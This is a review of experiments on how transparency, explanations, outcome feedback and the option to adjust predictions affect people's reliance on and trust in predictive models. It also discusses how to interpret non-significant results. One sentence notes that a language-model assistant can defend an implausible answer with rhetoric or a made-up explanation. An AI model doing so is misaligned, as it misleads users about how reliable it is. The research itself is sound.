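### Experiment 2: prices a tenth as high

Most Americans are unfamiliar with Manhattan apartment prices, and people who don't know what an apartment should cost may treat any model the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought the prices close to the national median.

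People again simulated the clear two-feature model most accurately, with an average error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. Average deviation was again similar for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, at about $14,000 for both (p = .626).

This time the researchers had predicted that clear models would make people worse at correcting the large mistakes, and that the effect would be stronger for apartment 12, the more unusual of the two. On apartment 12, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price (p < .001). On apartment 11 the difference was not significant (p = .069), perhaps because two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment are not odd enough. The evidence of harm on apartment 12 is more convincing than after the first experiment, because the researchers had now found the effect twice and predicted it the second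 time.

### What people said and what they did

In Experiment 1, people's average confidence that the model was right was 0.25 points higher on the five-point scale for the clear two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box (p < .001). The difference was small, at 0.23 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied (Cohen's d = 0.23). But people's estimates deviated just as much from the clear model's predictions as from the black box's.

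In Experiment 2, which differed from the first only in the prices, the difference in confidence shrank to a Cohen's d of 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .303). Because the researchers had not planned to compare confidence ratings in Experiment 1 and the result did not recur, the experiments are only weak evidence that transparency changes what people say about a model. There is stronger evidence that transparency did not change how closely people followed the clear two-feature model, because the researchers planned that comparison and found the same thing both times.

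The confidence rating is the closest measure of reported trust in these experiments, since participants never filled out a trust questionnaire. The researchers changed how they described their results. In the abstract of an early version, they reported no significant difference in "multiple measures of trust." In an earlier version, they labeled the hypothesis about deviation "Trust" and explained that a smaller deviation "indicates higher trust." In the published abstract, they wrote only that people did not follow the clear model's predictions more closely. The newer wording is more accurate, because deviation and weight of advice measure reliance. People who cite the experiments as proof that transparency does not affect trust are using the older interpretation.

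### Experiment 3: estimates before and after seeing the model

In the third experiment, the researchers measured weight of advice, so they needed people to give an estimate both before and after seeing the model's prediction.

The researchers first tried asking for both estimates one apartment at a time. People estimated a price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. But those who saw the clear two-feature model soon began to make first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people's were, even before seeing the prediction for that apartment (p < .001). They had apparently learned the weights and started using them. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers remarked that this shift could itself count as a measure of trust. People who rely on a model in this unusual way adopt its method and not just its answers,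 and a black box gives them much less opportunity to do so. Weight of advice would not capture this reliance, because someone whose first estimate is already close to the prediction has little room to move toward it.

The researchers had people price all twelve apartments before telling them about the model, so that the display would not influence their first estimates. The 1,000 participants then went through the apartments again. For each one, they saw a reminder of their first estimate, then the model's prediction, and gave a final price. They practiced on only three apartments. The researchers excluded one person who reported technical difficulties.

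They also added a group that saw the same display as people with the eight-feature black box, but with the label "Human Expert" instead of "Model." Earlier research by Logg had found that people who know nothing about the quality of advice follow it more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm.

| Display | Average weight of advice | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 0.64 | $123,000 |
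| Clear, eight features | 0.64 | $125,000 |
| Black box, two features | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| Black box, eight features | 0.60 | $131,000 |
| "Human expert" | 0.61 | $127,000 |

People in every group moved most of the way toward the model's predictions. The weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box. Neither this difference (p = .205) nor the difference in deviation (p = .384) was significant.

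The "human expert" label made no significant difference. The researchers thought their result differed from Logg's because their participants gained experience with the advice over twelve apartments. But that experience must have been limited. Participants saw the practice apartments before they had heard of the model, and the test didn't show what the apartments had sold for, so they could compare the predictions only with their own estimates.

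This time, people who saw the clear models corrected the inflated prices of apartments 11 and 12 about as well as people who saw a black box (p = .337 and p = .847).

### The effect of transparency on its own

The planned comparison is between a clear two-feature model and an eight-feature black box, which differ in both transparency and number of features. This makes sense if simplicity and transparency both increase reliance, since comparing the extremes should then give the largest difference. But people might follow a black box more readily when they know it uses all eight features, and this could hide the effect of transparency.

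The averages from Experiment 3 leave room for this. Among people with the two-feature model, the weight of advice was 0.64 if they could see the weights and 0.55 if they could not, which is a larger difference than the one the researchers had planned to test. The paper's appendix also reports tests of transparency alone, which compare the two clear groups together with the two black-box groups together:

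| Measure | Clear models | Black boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation, Experiment 1 | about $160,000 | about $148,000 | .016 |
| Deviation, Experiment 3 | about $124,000 | about $137,000 | .041 |
| Weight of advice, Experiment 3 | 0.64 | about 0.58 | .001 |

People followed the clear models slightly less closely than the black boxes in Experiment 1 and slightly more closely in Experiment 3. These differences in how far people's estimates deviated from the models' were only about 1% of the average apartment price of $1.2 million, and the researchers had not registered hypotheses about them. In Experiment 2 the difference was in the same direction as in Experiment 1 but was not significant (p = .069).

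The reversal may have occurred because participants in Experiments 1 and 2 saw the model before making their own estimates, whereas participants in Experiment 3 had already priced every apartment. In Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment, the effect of explanations also depended on whether people decided first, but that effect was on reported trust, not reliance, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The reversal is still a reason not to treat "transparency has no effect on reliance" as an exact summary of these results, since transparency may have small effects whose direction depends on the procedure.

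### Experiment 4: a warning about unusual apartments

Clear models made people worse at correcting the price of apartment 12 in the first two experiments but not in the third. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations, which could both be true.

One was information overload, by which the researchers meant too much to look at rather than too much to remember. A display full of weights and sums may draw attention away from the apartment, so people miss details such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In Experiment 3, people looked at every apartment before any weights appeared.

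The other explanation was anchoring. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who saw the clear two-feature model could simulate it well, so they guessed a price that was too high and may have stuck close to it. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a more reasonable anchor. In Experiment 3, the screen showed people their own first estimate instead.

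In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model, shown as either transparent or a black box. For unusual apartments, they warned half of the 800 participants about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of the unusual apartments was apartment 12 from earlier. The other was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model predicted a price of about $1.1 million for it. An ordinary apartment always came between them.

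| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

Among people who got no warning, those who saw the clear model priced each apartment about $110,000 higher than those who saw the black box (p < .001). So the clear model made people worse at correcting mistakes even when they had no guess of their own on the screen. Anchoring on their own guesses may have contributed in the earlier experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation.

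With the warning, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = .996). For the 350-square-foot apartment, it fell to about $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = .101). The warning lowered estimates in both groups, but by more among people who saw the clear model, which is consistent with more of them having overlooked the odd layout. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the narrowing is unlikely to be due to chance for the 726-square-foot apartment, but could be for the 350-square-foot one.

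These results are consistent with information overload but do not prove it, since the researchers did not record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. Another possible explanation is that seeing the calculation made the inflated price look justified, so transparency increased reliance on the model in the cases where people should have relied on it less. But if a visible calculation made prices more convincing in general, people should also have followed the clear models more closely on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, and they did not.

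Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from the first two experiments, focusing on the clear eight-feature model, the display with the most information. In both experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at simulating the model, deviated the most from its predictions, and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the differences in accuracy were small. In Experiment 1, the largest difference in average error between any two groups with a model was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

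### The limits of one task

All four experiments used the same task, kind of model and kind of participant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that results might differ for data scientists or experts in a field, for tasks such as medical diagnosis or bail decisions, and for models such as decision trees or neural networks. The experiments were also short, and someone who uses a model every day for a year might understand it in a way that a person who sees twelve apartments does not.

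Requiring identical predictions made the comparison fair but ruled out some kinds of model. In tasks such as image recognition, a large neural network usually outperforms any model simple enough to read, so an experimenter could not present both with the same predictions. The researchers argued that the black-box groups could still stand in for people using complex systems, because participants could not know that the hidden model was a simple formula.

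The models themselves may also have put people off. A model that leaves out the number of bedrooms might seem unreasonable to someone who has rented or bought a home. The researchers suggested that people might have thought better of the two-feature model if they had known that the other six facts would hardly improve its accuracy. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for total rooms, so an extra room lowered the predicted price if everything else stayed the same. This happened because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it could easily look like a mistake. Only people who saw the weights could have been put off by it, whereas everyone with the two-feature model, clear or black box, knew that it used just two features. The experiments show the effect of making these particular models transparent, and another model might have made a better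 impression.

Participants also received a fixed payment of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they lost no money by ignoring a good prediction or accepting a bad one. A buyer with savings at stake might study the model's weights more carefully.

### Advice for designers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that designers of systems that show people a model's predictions could train a second model to detect unusual cases and warn users about them. Designers could also ask users for their own estimate before showing the model, and hide the weights until a user asks to see them. The researchers had tested only warnings they wrote themselves for apartments they already knew to be odd, which is easier than finding odd cases automatically. Asking for an estimate first may not help in every task, since people who decided first in Spillner and colleagues' experiment accepted more of the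 AI's wrong suggestions.

The researchers still saw uses for transparency. Lawmakers may still require it for models used in court. It also makes a model's faults easier to find. Because the model was transparent, the researchers could see that $350,000 per bathroom was unreasonable for a small apartment, so they knew how to construct apartments that the model would overprice. A clear model with few features is also the right choice when people need to predict what it will do.

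They also mentioned a possible benefit of transparency that their experiments could not detect. Every participant with a model had to look at its predictions, but people outside a laboratory can refuse to use one. If they find simple, transparent models more appealing, they may adopt one where they would have rejected a black box. In Experiment 1, having any model reduced the average error by at least $83,000, far more than the $16,000 difference between the best and worst displays. Transparency could therefore improve decisions by making people more willing to use a model, even if they then follow it no more closely than they would a black box.

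## Later experiments comparing explanations with feedback and with user control

Later experimenters tried tasks other than predicting apartment prices, and explanations other than a row of weights. They also compared explanations with telling people how each case turned out, and with letting them change the model's predictions.

### Predicting second dates

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, and used a different screen design each time.

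For each couple, participants saw both people's age and race, a score for how similar their interests were, and the ratings the two had given each other on six qualities, such as attractiveness and ambition. Participants answered on a slider from 0% to 100%. They first judged twelve couples on their own, including two for practice. Then they saw the same twelve again with the AI's predictions and could revise their answers.

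The AI combined many decision trees, so it was too complicated for anyone to read directly. It was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data. The researchers had balanced the data so that half the couples were matches, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

In the second round, participants were randomly assigned to three equal groups. The first saw only the AI's prediction. The second saw the prediction and a global explanation, a SHAP bar chart of the facts that most influenced the model's predictions across all couples. The third saw the prediction and a local explanation, a LIME bar chart of the facts that influenced the prediction for the couple in question. Half of each group also received outcome feedback, which told them after each final answer whether the couple had gone on a second date. In the first experiment, the feedback screen also showed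 the participant's score next to the AI's.

Participants earned $1 or $2 for taking part and up to $5 more for accuracy. For each of the ten couples that counted, they received

$0.50 × (1 − (outcome − final prediction)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the couple went on a second date and 0 if they did not. Someone who left the slider at 50% every time would have earned $3.75 of the $5, so even perfect foresight was worth only $1.25 more than no judgment at all. This is a weak incentive, but the apartment experiments had offered none.

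### Feedback raised reliance more than explanations did

Ahn and colleagues measured the weight of advice and called it "behavioral trust," though it is a measure of reliance. Their formula keeps track of direction:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction)

Suppose a participant first says 40% and the AI predicts 60%. A final answer of 30% gives a weight of −0.5, which the researchers called contradicting the AI, and a final answer of 80% gives a weight of 2, which they called overshooting. They excluded cases where the first estimate was less than 15 percentage points from the AI's prediction. They then expressed each weight as the number of standard deviations from the average for that couple, so that differences in difficulty between couples would not affect the comparison.

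The researchers expected feedback and both kinds of explanation to raise the weight of advice. The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each estimate is the midpoint of its interval.

| Added to the prediction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 [0.163, 0.443] | 0.27 [0.103, 0.439] |
| Global explanation | 0.15 [0.009, 0.289] | 0.09 [−0.078, 0.257] |
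| Local explanation | 0.13 [−0.004, 0.273] | 0.14 [−0.030, 0.304] |

Feedback had a clear effect both times. The four estimates for explanations are all positive, but they are only about half as large or smaller, and only one of their intervals excludes zero. Ahn and colleagues concluded that explanations "led to no robust improvements in trust." That is a fair description, although the intervals also include effects as large as the one for feedback.

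Ahn and colleagues directly compared global with local explanations and found no difference, but they did not report a direct comparison of feedback with explanations. In a rough calculation from the published intervals, feedback's effect was larger by 0.13 to 0.18 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.14 in the first experiment and ±0.17 in the second. Feedback probably had a larger effect than explanations, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that feedback had an effect.

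The researchers had also predicted that feedback would matter most to people who had no explanation, but they found no sign of this. The intervals for the interactions between feedback and explanation extend about 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the estimates, so the experiments could have missed a moderate interaction.

It is unclear whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding. At the end, participants in all six groups, including people who had seen only a prediction, rated how easy the AI system was to understand at around 4 out of 5 or higher on average. Ahn and colleagues did not measure simulatability, so it is possible that the explanations had little effect on reliance because people learned little from them.

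People who use explanations may still trust an AI more than people who don't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied people checking facts with an AI's help, and linked use of the AI's explanations to higher scores on a trust questionnaire and use of the underlying evidence to lower scores. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This person's distrust came first and determined what they read, so a correlation like this can't show that explanations raise trust.

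### Departures from the registered plan

Ahn and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in March 2020, but their published analysis differs from that plan in several ways. They had planned to exclude only cases in which the first estimate was within 5 points of the AI's prediction, but later widened the range to 15 points because, they explained, the slider moved in steps of 5, which made small revisions difficult. They had also registered the usual formula for weight of advice, which ignores direction.

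The researchers repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 points to check whether the choice of cutoff mattered. Feedback had a significant effect every time, though with the registered cutoff the effect shrank to about 0.23 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. The one significant result for global explanations was no longer significant at any of the three other cutoffs. Local explanations had no significant effect in either experiment at any cutoff, although some of their effects became significant when the two experiments were pooled.

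They also changed the measure of accuracy. They had planned to use the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a person's predictions separate the couples who matched from those who did not. This measure turned out to be unstable with only ten couples per person, so they used the average distance between prediction and outcome instead.

The plan also listed questions about self-reported trust and willingness to use the model's predictions, but the paper gives results only for the question about ease of understanding. It therefore doesn't show whether explanations or feedback changed either.

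### Why accuracy improved less than reliance

The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more should have improved their predictions. Feedback reduced their error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment [−0.265, −0.058]. In the second, the reduction was only about 0.05 and was not significant [−0.169, 0.063]. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment.

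To find out why, Ahn and colleagues looked at how the weights were spread out, which they had not planned to do. Feedback had made people's reactions more extreme in both directions:

| Share of cases | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the AI (weight below 0) | 3.17% | 6.57% |
| Stayed between the first estimate and the AI's prediction | about 88% | about 72% |
| Overshot the AI's prediction (weight above 1) | 8.48% | 21.34% |

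Overshooting raises the average weight of advice without bringing anyone closer to the advice. A participant who moves from 40% to 80% when the AI predicts 60% is as far from the AI's prediction as before but has a weight of 2. Some of the increase that the researchers described as trust must come from such cases. They interpreted overshooting as trusting the AI too much, but a participant might instead take the AI's 60% as a sign that the couple will match, then use their own judgment to decide how confident to be.

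Some overshooting was associated with better predictions. In the researchers' analysis, error fell as the weight of advice rose to about 2, and increased beyond that. Overshooting can help because the true outcome is always 0 or 1. If the AI predicts 72%, an answer of 90% is more accurate than the AI's when the couple goes on a second date and less accurate when they don't. With feedback, participants made more very small errors and more very large ones.

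In both experiments, feedback had no significant effect on squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The bonus also depended on squared error, so there is no clear evidence that participants earned more by seeing the outcomes.

Participants contradicted the AI for a different reason. Those who got feedback gave the AI's advice less weight for the next couple if they had moved toward its prediction and then found that their first estimate had been better. Participants without feedback did not react this way, since they could not know when the advice had hurt them. A model that is right 79% of the time will regularly make people's estimates worse, and those who then rely on it less lose the benefit of its better average accuracy.

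All participants in these experiments saw the same fairly good AI, so feedback mostly gave them reason to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concerns language-model assistants that differ in reliability, and reports that feedback about the true answer appears crucial for people to adjust to how reliable an assistant is. Some earlier experiments had found that people could tell good advice from bad without feedback. A language model can defend an implausible answer with rhetoric or a made-up explanation, which may explain the difference.

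### Algorithm aversion and the wish for control

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Most participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose the algorithm. Those who had watched it make forecasts were much more likely to choose the person, even if they had seen the algorithm do better.

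The same three researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). One theory of algorithm aversion was that people believe an algorithm is bound to make mistakes, whereas a human could in principle be perfect. The researchers reasoned that people might accept an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a math test. Participants could use a statistical model and knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

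When participants had to take the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second study with 816 people, 47% of those offered the fixed model chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount. Those who chose an adjustable model didn't use all the freedom they had, and with a limit of 10 percentiles they changed its predictions by 5 on average.

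People's willingness to use a model can evidently change a lot without a comparable change in trust. In both studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked how confident people were in the model's forecasts and found no differences between the groups that they thought worth discussing. In another version, the forecasts came from a person, and the option to adjust them raised the share of participants who chose them from 21% to 41%. The increase was similar for an algorithm's forecasts (46% to 69%). People therefore want control over advice in general, regardless of how the algorithm works.

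A third study tested whether people would stay with a model after seeing its errors. Participants made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use its predictions unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. The researchers pointed out that this comparison is not quite fair, because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had not found out how badly they might do.

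### A transparent model that people could turn down

Dietvorst and colleagues told participants nothing about how their model worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that people might adopt a transparent model where they would refuse a black box, but could not test this. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, published in August 2025, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues varied both how much of a model people saw and how far they could change its predictions.

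Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. They knew the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. The model was a generalized additive model, which has the form

prediction = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + … + f₆(type of day)

Like the apartment formula, the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. But each f can be a curve instead of a fixed weight, so demand might rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. One plot per feature shows the entire model. Participants saw all six plots in half of the conditions (white-box) and none in the other half (black-box).

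The experiment had three levels of control:

- *Can't change*: participants used the model's predictions exactly as they were or not at all.
- *Adjust by 50*: participants who used the model could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes.
- *Use freely*: participants saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked.

Everyone learned that the model was off by 80 bikes on average, that demand averaged 190 bikes an hour, and that accurate predictions would earn them a bonus of up to £5. Participants at the first two levels then chose once whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. Those who declined never saw its predictions. The researchers didn't ask the "use freely" group to choose, because that group could already ignore the model by changing its predictions to anything they liked.

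Control again made a large difference. Of the 88 people who could adjust the model, 65 chose it (73.9%), compared with 47 of the 92 who could not adjust it (51.1%), a significant difference (p = .003). Transparency made hardly any difference. Of the 97 people who saw the plots, 62 chose the model (63.9%), compared with 50 of the 83 who were given it as a black box (60.2%, p = .724).

The gap in adoption for transparency is 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±14 points. Bohlen and colleagues can therefore rule out that the plots raised adoption by 23 points, as the option to adjust appeared to do. They can't rule out an increase of 10 or 15 points, which would matter to a company trying to get its staff to use a model.

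Transparency may also have helped people predict. The table shows the average error in bikes.

| Level of control | Saw the plots | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Can't change | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust by 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Use freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the plots did better at every level, but the overall difference was not significant (p = .09). Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. Even if the effect is real, it may not come from trust. The plots show how weather and time of day affect demand, so people who chose not to use the model could have used what they learned to improve their own predictions, much as people did with the visible weights in the trial version of the third apartment experiment.

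The plots had a limited chance to influence the decision. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the researchers did not measure how closely anyone looked at them. The plots also described the model as a whole, so participants would have had to work out for themselves what the plots implied for a particular hour. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations, which let people change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, might work better.

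### Choosing a model and following one

Bohlen and colleagues measured whether people would choose to use a model, whereas Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved toward predictions they had been shown. The two measures can differ greatly for the same person. Someone who thinks a model is about as good as they are has good reason to average its prediction with their own, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. If they are offered the same model but can't change its predictions, they have to accept all of them or none. A plot that makes them think slightly better of the model may raise their weight of advice only to 0.55 but switch their choice from no to yes. If someone is sure they can beat the model, the same plot may affect how much weight they give to a prediction they see without changing their choice.

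*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people's preference for an algorithm's advice over another person's weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gave 292 people a choice between an algorithm and another, equally accurate participant. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its recommendations added only 7 percentage points. Control may matter less when people aren't being asked to give up their own judgment.

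This distinction may also explain why feedback drove people away from algorithms in the 2015 experiments but increased reliance in the dating experiments. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed a similar contradiction in research on forecasting. Feedback turned people against algorithms in studies where they predicted an outcome from a set of facts, but toward algorithms in studies where they extended a series of past values. However, people in the first group of studies chose a source of forecasts, while those in the second received advice, and researchers measured how far they followed it. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose a source in both kinds of forecasting, the difference disappeared. The dating experiments fit this account, since participants predicted from a set of facts but received advice, and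 feedback made them follow it more.

Researchers still disagree about how common algorithm aversion is. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) found very little of it in two forecasting experiments that gave people human and algorithmic information side by side. However, people were more likely to notice better performance by a human than by an algorithm.

Refusing to use a model can lower a person's accuracy by much more than the way the model is displayed changes it. In the bike experiment, 68 people refused the model, and only one of them predicted more accurately than it did.

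## What a finding of no significant difference can show

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" is among the most common misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They point out that such a result can arise in two ways. The true difference may be too small to matter, or it may be large enough to matter but the experiment has too few participants, or participants who vary too much, to detect it reliably. The p-value alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the size of the difference and its margin of error often do.

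### Chance, sample size and power

Suppose that seeing a model's weights has no effect on anyone. Two groups of 250 people will still differ a little in how closely they follow the model, because chance puts a few more stubborn people in one group than in the other. This is sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size. For two groups of n people each,

standard error of the difference = s × √(2/n)

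where s is the standard deviation among people. It takes four times as many participants to cut the standard error in half.

In the first apartment experiment, people deviated from the clear two-feature model by $155,000 on average and from the eight-feature black box by $151,000. The test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published imply a standard error of about $7,000 for this $4,000 difference. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

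$4,000 ± (1.96 × $7,000) = about −$10,000 to $18,000

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one contains zero, so the difference is not significant. But the data fit a true difference of $8,000 as well as zero, since both are $4,000 from the estimate. The data are evidence against transparency having brought people more than about $10,000 closer to the model's predictions, which is about 7% of the average deviation with the black box.

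Before an experiment, researchers choose the number of participants by considering its power, the probability of a significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot experiment to choose a sample with 80% power to detect a difference of $50,000 in deviation, which is a third of the average deviation. The experiment turned out to be more precise than planned. 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is roughly $20,000. After an experiment, the confidence interval is a better guide to what it could detect than the power calculation made beforehand.

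Some studies of explanations have been far smaller. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues divided 30 people among three groups, which saw real explanations, empty ones or none. With ten people in each group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it can't establish that two kinds of explanation produce similar trust. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) includes an experiment that, judging from its test statistics, had only 27 participants in three groups. The groups differed significantly in how often people switched to the AI's answer (p = .028) but not in how often they agreed with it (p = .537), and with so few participants the second result is very weak evidence that the groups agreed with the AI at similar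 rates.

### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

No statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. Someone first has to decide how large a difference must be to matter. In studies of lower back pain, for example, patients rate their pain on a scale of 100 millimeters, and researchers treat 9 millimeters as the smallest important difference because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point. The article on *baymedr*, a software package for such analyses, leaves this choice to experts in the subject because it is not a statistical question.

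The usual method is an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests. Let d be the observed difference and SE its standard error.

1. Choose a margin Δ, so that any true difference between −Δ and +Δ counts as negligible.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −Δ by calculating (d + Δ) / SE.
3. Test whether it is below +Δ by calculating (Δ − d) / SE.
4. If both results are greater than about 1.645, conclude that the difference is negligible, with at most a 5% risk of error if it is not.

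Calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ gives the same answer more quickly. The table applies the test to the first apartment experiment, using the rough standard error of $7,000.

| Margin | Step 2 | Step 3 | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 7.7 | 6.6 | Yes |
| $20,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 | Yes |
| $10,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Not shown |

With a margin of $10,000, the experiment fails only in step 3. It can't rule out that people followed the clear model $10,000 less closely, but it is evidence against the clear model increasing reliance by that much, which is the effect advocates of interpretability expect.

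The third apartment experiment is less conclusive. Weight of advice was about 0.04 higher for the clear two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. The experiment therefore doesn't exclude an increase from 0.60 to 0.69, which would be worth having if the model is good.

A weakness of these margins is that nobody set them in advance. Campbell and Gustafson note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that researchers are normally expected to choose the margin before they see any data. Otherwise they can always find one wide enough to call a difference negligible.

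A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 8 in favor of "no difference" means that the data are eight times as probable if there is no difference as they are under the alternative. For the first apartment experiment, the Bayes factor is about 8 with the default settings of common software, which allow for very large effects, but only about 1.3 if the alternative is an effect of around 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a tiny one.

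Equivalence tests and Bayes factors seem to be rare in research on explanations and trust, and neither Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues reported any. Researchers have used Bayes factors to study other influences on trust. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* applies them to disclaimers about AI-generated information, and *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) applies them to different modes of AI assistance.

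### A small effect in the dating experiments

Ahn and colleagues' dating experiments produced four estimates of how much explanations raise the weight people give to advice. The estimates were between 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations, and only one was significantly different from zero. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so 0.2 is a reasonable margin for an equivalence test. All four estimates fail that test because the upper ends of their 90% intervals, which are between 0.23 and 0.28, exceed 0.2. The three nonsignificant estimates are therefore inconclusive, since they rule out neither a zero effect nor one larger than 0.2.

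Combining the two experiments gives a more precise answer. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

pooled estimate = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1/SE²

For global explanations, the standard errors are about 0.071 and 0.086, so the first experiment gets 59% of the weight. The pooled estimate is 0.59 × 0.15 + 0.41 × 0.09, or about 0.12.

The meaning of this number depends on how the statistical model codes the groups, because Ahn and colleagues included interactions between explanations and feedback. If the model codes each treatment as 0 for absent and 1 for present, the estimate for explanations applies only to people who got no feedback. If it uses −½ and +½ instead, the estimate is an average over people with and without feedback. Judging by the published intervals, the model probably used 0 and 1. With equal groups, the intervals for interactions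 should be √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as those for explanations under 0-and-1 coding, and twice as wide under −½-and-+½ coding. In the first experiment, the widths are 0.396 and 0.280, a ratio of 1.41.

Adding half of each interaction to the estimate for explanations gives the average over everyone. The table shows both versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These are rough calculations from the published intervals, not results that Ahn and colleagues reported.

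| Added to the prediction | Effect without the other treatment | Effect averaged over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.29 [0.18, 0.40] | 0.26 [0.20, 0.32] |
| Global explanation | 0.12 [0.02, 0.23] | 0.10 [0.03, 0.18] |
| Local explanation | 0.14 [0.03, 0.24] | 0.11 [0.04, 0.19] |

All the intervals are above zero, so explanations probably did make people follow the AI slightly more, though by less than half as much as feedback did. The intervals for the averages over everyone are also entirely below 0.2. The effect can therefore be statistically significant and still pass the equivalence test, because passing only requires the effect to be too small to matter by a given standard.

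Most of the separate experiments missed the effect because they had too few participants to detect it reliably. If the true effect is 0.12 standard deviations, the first experiment had about a 39% chance of a significant result and the second about 29%. An experiment of the same design would need around 2,200 participants for 80% power. A reader who counts significant results would conclude that explanations usually fail, even though the same small effect could produce all four estimates.

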